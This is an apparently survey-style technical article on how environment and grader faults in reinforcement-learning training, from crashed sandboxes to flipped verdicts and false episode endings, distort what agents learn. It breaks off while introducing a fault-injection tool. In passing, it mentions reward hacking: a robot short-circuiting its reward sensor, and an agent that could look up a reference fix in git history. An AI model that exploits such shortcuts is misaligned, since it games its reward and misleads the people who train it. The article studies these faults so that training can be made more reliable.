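# Which Faults in Training Environments Corrupt Agent Learning Most

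## Training environments and the ways distributed systems fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. For agents built on language models, the environment is software: a code repository with a command line, a web browser or a business database, plus a grader that judges the result. This software sometimes crashes, stalls, returns old data or gives wrong verdicts. The agent has no other view of its task during training, so it learns from these faults too.

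Engineers of distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have long classified component failures by how the faulty component behaves towards the others. These classes apply quite well to training environments, but a type of failure that counts as safe in a distributed system can be unsafe in a training run because of how the training software handles a missing answer.

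### How an agent learns from its environment

An agent that repairs bugs, for example, starts with a description of the bug and a sandbox, an isolated container that holds a copy of the repository and runs commands. The agent reads the text in front of it (the observation) and writes a command (the action). The sandbox executes the command and returns the output, which is the next observation. After dozens or hundreds of these turns, the agent submits a patch or reaches a limit, and the episode ends. A verifier runs tests on the patch and turns the outcome into a number, the reward. The trainer, the software that runs the learning algorithm, gathers this trajectory with many others and updates the model's weights.

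*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes a large system of this kind. Its verifier uses two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests expose the bug and should pass once it is fixed, while pass-to-pass tests check that behaviour that already worked still works. The agent earns the core score, which carries the most weight in the reward, only if every test in both sets passes. The reward for a session of two hundred turns can therefore depend on one verdict at the end, and a fault in the few seconds that produce it affects the training signal for all two hundred turns.

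Older reinforcement-learning software handles the whole exchange in one function call. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running test code before any training. In that code, the call takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". Terminated means that the task ended, and truncated means that a time limit cut it off. Many algorithms depend on this distinction because they add an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected after a truncation, but add nothing after a true ending. If this calculation doesn't account for the ending, value from one episode leaks into another. The textbook lists this as a common bug.

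How the reward becomes an update depends on the algorithm. A popular choice for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which lets the agent attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

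An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The formula judges each attempt relative to the others in its group, not against an absolute standard.

This makes every attempt's score depend on every other's. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one bug, and two succeed with reward 1 while six fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If the sandbox of one successful attempt dies before the tests run and the trainer records a 0 for it, the remaining success rises to +2.65. The correct patch in the dead sandbox gets −0.38, and the update makes the agent less likely to write it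 again. This single fault changes all eight advantages and reverses the sign of one. If the same fault had struck all eight sandboxes, every reward would have equaled the mean, and the agent would have learned nothing from the group, which wastes the attempts but doesn't mislead the agent.

The KwaiKAT Team itself chose PPO (proximal policy optimization), arguing that methods like GRPO assign credit too coarsely over a long session. Its software also often splits one session into several training samples that share an outcome but not a beginning, which makes it hard to say what the "group" is. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and measures each attempt against that prediction instead of against its siblings. A false reward can still do harm, because it enters both the advantage and the critic's training target.

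### Why a training run is a distributed system

A small experiment can run the agent, the environment and the trainer in one process, where a message can hardly be lost, but larger experiments split them up. *The Training Grounds* (Lee, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, finds that production training has settled on running the trainer, the server that runs the model and the environment as three separate processes that communicate over a network interface. KAT-Coder adds a fourth part, a gateway that carries all traffic between the model and the environment. The parts are even more separate in robotics. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) gives the examples of simulators written in other programming languages and robots that reach the agent's model over a network.

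Each observation, action and reward is then a message, and the failure classes of distributed systems describe how messages and the components that send them can fail. These classes are defined against a specification of which response a component should give to each input, and within what time. In a crash fault, the component stops and gives no further responses. In an omission fault, one or more responses never arrive, but the component may still answer later requests. A timing fault is a response outside the permitted interval. The response is usually late, but it can also be early, as when a grader starts its tests before the agent's last edit has reached the disk. A value fault is a response that arrives on time but has the wrong content.

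It is hard to tell a slow process from a crashed one. According to lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, no method can detect crashes reliably when there is no guaranteed limit on how long a process or message will take. In practice, engineers pick a timeout and treat a process as dead if it hasn't responded by then. For a sandbox that compiles a large project, that timeout is a guess, and some sandboxes treated as dead would have responded a minute later.

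The last class, Byzantine failure, is named after a parable in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors, who can send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. In computing, the term covers a failed component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a system, and more broadly any arbitrary misbehaviour, malicious or not. The paper proves that with ordinary messages the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, so tolerating one traitor takes four generals. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, first established this result, which surprised engineers because they had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault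 in one of them.

Training runs rarely have the spare copies that this remedy requires, because an attempt typically has one sandbox and one grader. The remedy also ensures only agreement, not correctness, so the protocol can't detect the error when a grader sends the same wrong verdict to everyone.

Most of these classes are nested. A crash is an omission that never ends, and an omission is a response that is infinitely late, so crash faults fall within omission faults and omission faults within timing faults. Byzantine faults include all the other classes. *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) uses this ordering to derive a family of message protocols for "increasingly general failure classes", from omission through timing to a restricted form of Byzantine failure. Value faults are a special case of Byzantine faults but fall outside the omission and timing classes,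 so a system that tolerates any delay may still have no defence against a wrong number that arrives on time.

The nesting of failure classes has a complication that matters for sandboxes. A component that crashes and restarts in its initial state loses its earlier state, so its later responses may be wrong, which makes the crash more than an omission. If a container restarts from a clean copy of the repository in the middle of an attempt, the agent's edits are lost, and the next test run will report that the bug is still there, with no delay or other sign of a fault.

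In practice, engineers use these ideas to specify a component's failure semantics, the class of failures it is likely to show. Programmers who build on that component prepare only for that class. A trainer that catches errors and retries can handle crashes, but it has no code to handle a plausible but false number.

Failures also change class as they move up through the layers of a system. If a network link corrupts a message and a checksum exposes the damage, the receiver discards the message, which usefully turns a value fault into an omission. Failures can also change in the other direction. A clock that stops has crashed, but a program that keeps reading it will put false times on everything it sends, so the crash becomes a value fault.

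### Two meanings of "fail-silent"

Fail-silence in the strict sense is desirable because a node's neighbours get either a correct output or none. Brasileiro (1995), in *Constructing Fail-Controlled Nodes for Distributed Systems*, describes a fail-silent node as one that halts when it detects a failure, so that no erroneous result becomes visible outside it. His cheapest version runs the same computation on two ordinary processors, compares their outputs before anything leaves the node, and stops the node if they differ. Brasileiro, Ezhilchelvan and colleagues (1996), in *Implementing fail-silent nodes for distributed systems*, write that such a node "either functions correctly or stops functioning after an internal failure is detected".

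In everyday speech, a program that "fails silently" does nearly the reverse. It keeps running and delivers something wrong without raising an error. Gou and Lu use "silent" this way, for faults that raise no error or warning while training continues. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) use a third sense, in which a server is fail-silent if its clients do not know that it has halted. Brasileiro calls a node fail-stop if the system's other nodes can detect that it has halted. A fail-signal node also raises an exception when it detects a failure. Below, "fail-silent component" always has Brasileiro's meaning, and "silent fault" always means a fault that raises no error.

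A trainer can turn a fail-silent component's crash, the mildest class of fault, into a silent value fault with one line of code. Suppose the agent submits a correct patch, and the sandbox then detects an internal error and stops without sending anything false. The trainer waits for the reward until its timeout runs out, then fills the empty slot with zero because the update needs a number in every slot. Zero already means that the tests ran and the patch failed, so from then on nothing distinguishes the crash from a patch that failed its tests.

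Lamport and colleagues also fill gaps with a default. Their basic algorithm assumes that the generals can detect the absence of a message, and a lieutenant who receives no order acts as though the order were "retreat". This default is safe for two reasons. First, messages from loyal generals are assumed always to arrive, so a missing order proves that the commander is a traitor, and the default replaces no true order. Second, the lieutenants mainly need to take the same action, whether that is retreat or attack. Neither reason holds in training. The attempt behind a missing verdict may well have been correct, and the trainer needs true verdicts to tell good attempts from bad ones.

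Such substitutions occur in widely used software. Gou and Lu list a case in the reinforcement-learning library RLlib in which an agent with no previous observation on record received a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward. Their protocol for connecting environments to trainers follows the rule "never fill in a missing step" and stops the run if an environment disappears. Other fail-loud designs report the error and let the trainer retry, or leave the attempt out of the update (masking).

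### What each kind of fault can hit

The same kind of fault has different effects depending on where it occurs. It can affect the observation, the action, the reward, the end of the episode, or the state carried over from before the episode began. Lee notes that most academic benchmarks are stateless, meaning that each episode starts fresh, but that environments which imitate office work are not. One of them, EnterpriseOps-Gym, keeps 164 database tables across episodes, so what the agent does in one task changes what it finds in the next, and a fault in the tables persists into later episodes.

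The table arranges faults by failure class and target. Entries that begin with "KAT-Coder" come from the KwaiKAT Team's account of its own training, and those that begin with the name of a software library come from Gou and Lu's list of faults found in practice. "Injected" marks faults that Gou and Lu deliberately introduced in simulated control tasks. The remaining entries are illustrations. Gou and Lu sort their faults only by field, so the failure classes assigned here are based on the definitions above.

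| | Observation | Action | Reward | Episode end | Carried-over state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash** | The sandbox dies in mid-task and no more output arrives | – | The grader dies before the tests finish | The worker dies, and news of the ending never reaches the trainer | The database restarts from its first snapshot, without the records that earlier tasks wrote |
| **Omission** | KAT-Coder: one misalignment at the sandbox boundary could empty the observations of about 40 later steps | Injected: the environment skips a step, so the action has no effect | Tianshou 0.4.2: rewards earned while the opponent moved disappeared | Injected: no notice of a time limit, so two episodes look like one | One database write from the previous task is missing |
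| **Timing** | Injected: the previous step's observation arrives again | Injected: the previous step's action runs again | Injected: the previous step's reward arrives again | KAT-Coder: nearly full disks slowed sandboxes until attempts timed out | Cleanup after the last task is still running when the next one starts |
| **Value** | SuperSuit: data from the reset overwrote an episode's last observation | PettingZoo 1.22: continuous actions became whole numbers | KAT-Coder: wrong environment variables flipped verdicts | Injected: a time limit arrives as a true ending | KAT-Coder: git history could reveal the reference fix, so the team removed it |
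| **Byzantine** | The agent's test run uses one version of a library and the grader's uses another | KAT-Coder: the tokens in the training data differed from the tokens that the model had emitted | Gymnasium 1.3: the trainer got every reward, but the episode log lost the first | – | Two attempts in one group start from different copies of the repository |

Some placements are debatable. A stale observation could as easily be called a value fault as a timing fault, because it arrives on time but its content was correct one step earlier. The token mismatch in KAT-Coder arises from how servers handle tokens, the short fragments of text that language models read and write. Many model servers take the conversation so far as plain text and split it into tokens again at each turn, and the new tokens do not always match the old ones. The trainer may then give credit to a sequence that the model never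 produced. The KwaiKAT Team found this mismatch in about 40 percent of samples on tasks of around 200 turns, and removed it by sending tokens directly.

The faults in the upper rows generally leave a gap that software could notice, but this signal is not fully dependable. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so an empty observation does not show whether the agent's command worked or the sandbox lost the output. For the agent, the KAT-Coder fault in the omission row is therefore already a value fault, even without a default in the trainer.

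### Three measures of damage

"Corrupts learning most" can mean three things, and a ranking of faults depends on which one is in use.

The most familiar measure of a fault's damage is lost performance, the difference in score between an agent trained with the fault and one trained without it when both are tested in a clean environment. The difference has to be larger than the normal variation between fault-free runs that start from different random seeds. This measure captures crashed runs, wasted attempts and slow progress.

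A fault that changes what an agent learns is harder to see in a score than one that only slows learning. Suppose the trainer records a zero whenever a sandbox exceeds ten minutes. If sandboxes are slow by chance, the false zeros fall on careful and careless attempts alike, and the agent needs more data to learn the same lesson. If they are slow because the agent ran the full test suite, the zeros fall on the attempts that checked their work, and the agent learns to stop checking. Both cases might produce the same number of false zeros, but the error in the second is systematic because it depends on the agent's behaviour, so the agent can learn to trigger or avoid it. The habit of not checking might hardly affect the score on a benchmark that examines only the final patch.

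A fault can also change what an agent learns while rewards go up. If the git history had stayed in KAT-Coder's repositories, an agent could have learned to look up the fix, and every measure inside the training run would have improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that a broken environment can still produce a beautiful learning curve if the reward leaks information about the future.

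The third measure, an untrue record of the run, concerns the people who read the results more than the agent. Gou and Lu found that most of the silent faults they injected left the learning curve looking normal. One of their tests used Pendulum, a standard exercise in which the agent swings up a pole and loses points at every step that the pole is not upright and still, so the best possible total is 0. When they replaced every reward with zero, the training log showed a perfect score, but the resulting agents scored between −1,196 and −1,639 in a clean environment.

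Learning failed here too, but a fault can also corrupt the log without affecting learning. The Gymnasium fault in the table dropped a reward from the log but left the trainer's data alone, so the agent learned what it would have learned anyway. The fault did no damage by the first two measures. But if a research group trains its new method on the affected version and its baseline on another, the missing rewards will look like a difference between the methods.

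## Theory: which faults slow learning and which redirect it

A training run can tolerate a surprising number of wrong rewards, as long as they fall on the agent's attempts at random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many for GRPO, and the answer depends mostly on one number derived from the grader's two error rates. The derivation is short, and working through its steps shows where it stops applying to sandboxes that crash.

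### How random errors change the speed of learning

Take a single task, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent's next attempt at it is wrong. The grader rejects a share $\delta_{FN}$ of correct attempts (the false-negative rate) and accepts a share $\delta_{FP}$ of wrong ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct attempts that it accepts, $1-\delta_{FN}$. Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

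$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP}$$

A perfect grader has $J=1$. A grader that tosses a coin has $J=0$, and one that accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones has a negative $J$.

The average reward on the task combines the correct attempts that the grader accepts with the wrong ones that it accepts:

$$q = (1-p)(1-\delta_{FN}) + p\,\delta_{FP} = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$$

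Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Under GRPO's formula, a correct attempt in a large group has an average advantage of $(1-\delta_{FN}-q)/\sigma = Jp/\sigma$, and a wrong attempt has an average advantage of $(\delta_{FP}-q)/\sigma = -J(1-p)/\sigma$. The gap between them, which drives learning, is $J/\sigma$.

The last step turns this gap into a change in $p$. Rad and colleagues let one adjustable number $z$ set the probability of a wrong attempt, through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When correct attempts have the higher advantage, an update lowers $z$ by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the gap. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small near 0 and 1 because an agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails has little to compare. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$. With a learning rate $\eta$ and time $t$ in updates,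 the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, everything after the minus sign except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ rises or falls. When $J$ is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer and eventually vanish. When $J$ is exactly zero, $p$ has no tendency to rise or fall. When $J$ is below zero, correct attempts die out, and extra training makes the agent worse. A real agent can attempt a task in many correct and many incorrect ways, and the full equation has an extra factor for how its attempts spread over them. That factor is always positive, so the sign of $J$ still determines the direction. When Rad and colleagues trained a model on Python problems with deliberately falsified verdicts, the reversal came at $J = 0$, as the equation predicts.

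Suppose sandboxes crash at random in 10 percent of all attempts, and the trainer records a zero each time. Wrong attempts would have received a zero anyway, so only correct ones get a false verdict, which gives $\delta_{FN}=0.1$, $\delta_{FP}=0$ and $J=0.9$. If the grader instead returns the opposite verdict in 40 percent of cases, both error rates are 0.4 and $J=0.2$. Because $J$ is positive in both cases, the equation predicts that learning reaches the same end point as with a perfect grader, but more slowly. On a task that the agent gets right half the time, $p$ falls at about 90 percent of its normal speed with the crashes and at 20 percent with the flipped verdicts.

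Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a $J$ of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. (Their formula for relative speed inverts $J$, but the example is right.) The rule works well only for tasks of medium difficulty, because errors also change $\sigma$. Errors can slow an agent that is already good a great deal. When the agent fails only one attempt in ten, the crashes cut the speed to 69 percent of normal and the flipped verdicts cut it to 12 percent. With a perfect grader, such an agent's rewards hardly vary, so $\sigma$ is small and GRPO's division by it enlarges the few differences that remain. False zeros add variation and remove that boost. In the long run, $p$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a correct attempt, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

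False positives slow learning more than false negatives do while the agent is still bad. $J$ is 0.3 both for a grader that rejects 70 percent of correct attempts and for one that accepts 70 percent of wrong ones. But on a task that the agent gets wrong 87 percent of the time, learning is more than twice as fast with the first grader, according to the equation. Rad and colleagues' runs, which started at about 13 percent accuracy, also went better with false negatives. They connect this to the long-run rates of decay, but those rates favour false positives. The effect of $\sigma$ early in training seems a better explanation.

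The definition of $J$ also allows a comparison between classes of fault. Suppose that the grader is otherwise perfect and that a fault strikes a random share $c$ of attempts:

| Fault | $J$ | $J$ when $c$ is 10% | $J$ when $c$ is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader crashes and the trainer records 0 | $1-c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The grader crashes and the trainer records 1 | $1-c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The verdict on another attempt at the same task arrives | $1-c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
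| The grader returns the opposite verdict | $1-2c$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If faults are random, a lost or mixed-up verdict contains no information about the attempt, so it weakens the signal but can't reverse it, whichever default the trainer fills in. An opposite verdict weakens the signal twice as much, but the agent starts to learn the wrong thing only when more than half of all attempts receive one.

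### What "the same end point" leaves out

The equation describes averages, but a real run has a limited number of attempts. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that in REINFORCE, the simple learning rule from which GRPO descends, independent reward noise that averages zero leaves the average update unchanged but scatters individual updates more widely around it. At medium difficulty, a $J$ of 0.2 reduces the useful part of the update to a fifth and leaves the scatter about the same. The agent then needs roughly 25 times as many attempts for the useful part to stand out as clearly as before, which is more than most training budgets allow.

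Many trainers also add a KL penalty, which pulls the agent back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that $p$ then settles where this pull balances the reward, and that this point depends on $J$. With a strong penalty, the improvement over the starting model is roughly proportional to $J/\sigma$, so for a model that starts at 50 percent, flipping 40 percent of verdicts removes about four fifths of the final gain, and further training does not recover it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower final accuracy when the budget is fixed or the trainer uses a KL penalty.

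The equation applies to one task at a time, so an average crash rate can hide differences between tasks. A 10 percent crash rate could mean that every task loses a tenth of its attempts, which gives $J=0.9$ everywhere. It could also mean that a tenth of the tasks crash every time, perhaps because their repositories need more memory than the sandbox has. The average is still 0.9, but $J$ is 0 on those tasks and the agent learns nothing from them directly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of test suites that accept wrong programs, warns for a similar reason that averages are "the wrong resolution" for checking reward quality.

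### When the fault depends on what the agent does

Rad and colleagues' result assumes what they call block symmetry: for a given task, an attempt's expected advantage depends only on whether it is correct, not on the method that produced it. A sandbox that crashes more often under some methods than others breaks this assumption.

In a hypothetical case, an agent can either run the full test suite before it submits a patch or submit without testing. Running the tests helps it find its own mistakes but uses so much memory that the sandbox often crashes. The trainer records every crash as a zero, and the grader is otherwise perfect.

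| | Runs the full test suite | Skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved if the sandbox survives | 60% | 45% |
| Attempts in which the sandbox crashes | 40% | 0% |
| Attempts that earn a reward | 36% | 45% |

Only 60 percent of attempts survive, and 60 percent of those succeed, which gives the 36 percent. Skipping the tests earns more, so the agent learns to skip them, although running them is better by 15 percentage points. The agent learns the wrong habit even though the rewards contain no false positives.

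Youden's index does not reveal this problem. Suppose the agent starts by running the tests in half of its attempts, and its skill with and without testing stays fixed. Without crashes, 52.5 percent of its attempts would succeed, but only 40.5 percent earn a reward. The grader accepts about 77 percent of the correct attempts and none of the wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.77. The equation therefore predicts steady progress towards perfection, but the agent drifts towards skipping the tests. Its recorded reward rises from 40.5 to 45 percent, while the success rate it would have without crashes falls from 52.5 to 45 percent. $J$ also rises, reaching 1 when the agent no longer runs tests, because no sandbox crashes then and every verdict is correct.

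A more general version of the example shows what separates the two kinds of fault. Write $s(b)$ for the true success rate of a way of working $b$. If a fault strikes regardless of $b$, the average reward for that way of working is

$$\delta_{FP} + J\,s(b)$$

If the error rates don't depend on $b$, the same formula applies to every method's success rate, so the better method still earns more as long as $J$ is positive. Such a fault slows learning. If the error rates do depend on $b$, each method has its own formula, and the fault can change which one the agent prefers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, calling an error random if it is independent of the task and the agent's output, given the true verdict.

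A fault that depends on the agent's behaviour can reverse which habit the agent learns, but it doesn't always. In the example, testing scores lower than not testing only if more than 25 percent of the sandboxes crash, because 75 percent of 60 is 45. At a crash rate of 20 percent, testing still scores higher, 48 percent against 45, so the agent learns the right habit, but from a gap of 3 points instead of 15. The effect also depends on what the agent gives up to avoid the fault. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting symbol. The models dropped the symbol and then learned almost as well as usual, since it had never helped them with the arithmetic. The test suite does help, so an agent that stops using it to avoid the crash loses 15 points.

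Masking the crashed attempts would restore the right order in this example, because the surviving attempts succeed 60 and 45 percent of the time. But there is little theory yet on faults that depend on the agent's behaviour. Rad and colleagues analysed random errors, but there is no equivalent analysis of errors that the agent can learn to trigger under GRPO-style training. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field.

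### When rewards alone cannot reveal the fault

An older theory covers faults that depend on where the agent goes, though for a more abstract kind of agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment as a set of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can act differently in every state, turns the true reward into the reward that the agent observes. In one example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and from then on observes the maximum reward. The test-suite example fits the same scheme if one considers average rewards. The corruption lowers the average reward of one habit from 0.60 to 0.36 and leaves that of the other at 0.45.

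Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the environment from the start. Their first result is an impossibility theorem: if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two environments always add up to the same total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

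The agent with the two habits faces a small version of this problem. It would get the same rewards of 36 and 45 percent if no sandbox ever crashed and running the tests really were the worse habit. Even a better learning algorithm couldn't tell from the rewards alone whether crashes or the habit itself caused the lower score.

The theorem allows any corruption at all, so Everitt and colleagues also consider an easier case in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. They still construct environments in which regret comes close to the maximum, both for an agent that simply maximises the observed reward and for one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The second agent knows that some states are corrupt but cannot find out which, so it can end up settling in one of them.

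A second source of information about the same state helps. The agent can learn the true rewards if, for each state, it gets at least one reading from a source known to be free of corruption. Otherwise, it needs readings from more than $2q$ sources, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, so that the majority is always right. Three readings are enough to tolerate one corrupt source. (Lamport and colleagues' Byzantine generals problem requires four generals to tolerate one traitor, because the generals must also agree with one another about what they heard.) Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition, since the agent observes a state's reward only from that state. A training team could supply the trusted reading by rerunning a sample of attempts in a sandbox with enough memory for the full test suite. Three runs in the original sandbox would help much less, because the same memory shortage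 affects all three.

Everitt and colleagues also study a quantilising agent, which optimises less hard. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than going to the state with the highest. This works well if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Under the easy assumptions above, with at most 0.1 percent of states corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles, its average observed reward was about 0.92, but its true reward was less than 0.01. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 got a true reward of 0.77 with four good tiles, but only 0.05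 with one.

How long the corruption lasts also matters. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews work in which an adversary may corrupt both the rewards and the environment's behaviour, up to a fixed total amount. Over $K$ episodes, some algorithms can keep their regret on the order of $\sqrt{K} + C$, where $C$ is the total corruption, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. An outage that ruins a thousand episodes and then ends adds a fixed amount to $C$, so its effect on the average regret per episode shrinks as training continues. If a sandbox crashes in a steady share of episodes, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret will shrink.

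### Late observations

In theory, timing faults in observations are among the more benign. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the current state and the agent's action are enough to predict what comes next. But when observations arrive late, as *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) explains, the next observation depends on more than the last visible state and the latest action.

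The remedy is to enlarge the state. Suppose that an agent in a web browser sees page 1 of a list, clicks "next" twice, and still sees page 1 because the screen lags two steps behind. Page 1 alone is misleading, but page 1 together with two clicks implies page 3. For a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the enlarged state is

$$x = (s, a_1, \dots, a_\Delta)$$

where $s$ is the last state that the agent saw and $a_1,\dots,a_\Delta$ are the actions it has taken since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Bertsekas (1987) and Altman and Nain (1992) with showing that the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again in terms of $x$. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) adds that this reformulation preserves the best policy, so standard algorithms work without modification. They do have more to learn, however. With ten possible actions and a delay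 of three steps, there are a thousand times as many states.

Language-model agents usually have the enlarged state already, because their context contains the last output and every command since. But the agent also has to know how old its latest observation is, which it can learn if the delay is constant. For irregular delays, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) adds to the state a count of the steps since the last new observation, and extends the approach to observations that never arrive. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) tracks when each state becomes available and has the agent use the states in their original order, even if a later one arrives first. None of this helps when an old screenshot looks new, because without a timestamp the agent can't build the enlarged state. In practice, the timing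 fault has then become a value fault.

The best policy in a slow environment may also differ from the best one in a fast environment. An agent trained with a lagging browser may correctly learn to wait and check each page twice, then keep wasting steps by doing so in a browser that responds immediately.

### Time limits that look like true endings

A false message about the end of an episode can do more harm than a late observation. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the total future reward that the agent can expect from it, and they update each estimate partly from the estimate for the next state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct target for a task that could in principle go on indefinitely. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, it is

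$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task truly ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v$ is the current estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the software reports a time limit as a true ending, the algorithm uses the upper line instead of the lower one.

Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright and could do so forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value of standing is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Now suppose a time limit ends each episode after 200 steps, and the software reports the timeout as a fall. If every step looks the same to the robot, it learns a single value estimate, $\hat v$. One update in 200 has a target of 1, and the others have a target of $1 + 0.99\,\hat v$, so the estimate settles at about 67 instead of 100. With a limit of 50 steps,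 it settles at about 34. More data doesn't fix the error, because the algorithm is working correctly and converges to these values.

Such errors can change what the agent prefers. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move cost a point, and training episodes lasted only three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as a true ending always headed for the nearest goal. With the correct target, it learned to head for the 50-point goal from anywhere on the grid, even when the trip took longer than a training episode. The rewards were accurate in both cases, and only the treatment of the endings differed. On a harder task, a simulated one-legged robot trained with the correct target in episodes of 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps.

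This fault also depends on the agent's behaviour. A robot that falls early never reaches the time limit, but one that has learned to balance reaches it in nearly every episode, so false endings become more common as the agent improves. False endings can also make stored experience misleading. Some algorithms learn repeatedly from a buffer of past steps, and in one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, performance got much worse as the buffer grew. Once they corrected the target, the buffer's size made almost no difference.

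Some time limits are part of the task, such as a fixed number of turns to repair a bug. The episode then truly ends at the limit, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a jump earns one point but lands the player in a trap, where it loses a point at every later step. The best strategy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn if it doesn't know how much time is left.

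Methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO score a whole attempt by its actual rewards and don't build one estimate on another, so a false ending can't spread from state to state in this way. Time limits can still affect them through the reward. If every attempt that runs out of time gets a zero, that can penalise running the full test suite, just as giving every crash a zero does.

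## Controlled injection: which faults a training run reveals

Researchers can find out how much a fault matters by deliberately adding it to a working training run and comparing the result with the same run without it. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which engineers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests detect them. This is harder with learning programs because two runs of the same correct program produce different agents if they start from different random seeds, so a lower score may come from the planted bug or from an unlucky seed.

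Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, defined eleven bugs for reinforcement-learning programs, four of which alter what the environment returns. One adds random noise to the reward, one repeats the previous step's observation and reward, and two return outcomes unrelated to the agent's action. The team trained 20 agents for each combination of bug and algorithm on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and compared them with 20 agents trained without bugs.

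Unrelated outcomes at every step damaged the agents so badly that every comparison detected the fault. Noisy rewards were much harder to detect. The simplest comparison, which pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one and checks whether it scores clearly lower, missed the noise in all six combinations of task and algorithm. A statistical test on the two groups' scores detected it in one.

The result for repeated data depended on the algorithm. With PPO, no comparison showed a difference between healthy agents and agents that had received the previous step's data throughout training, though 20 agents may have been too few to show one. With DQN, which learns repeatedly from a buffer of stored steps, every comparison showed a difference on both tasks. An experiment with one algorithm therefore can't establish how harmful stale data is in general. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*,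 later based their planted bugs on a catalogue of real faults they had collected from software repositories.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

Gou and Lu applied mutation testing to the connection between environment and trainer. Their software, PlugRL, sends every observation, action and reward across this connection as an explicit message. On a single machine, training through PlugRL is deterministic, so two runs with the same seed end with byte-identical weights. If a run with that seed and a planted fault ends with different weights, the fault must have caused the difference.

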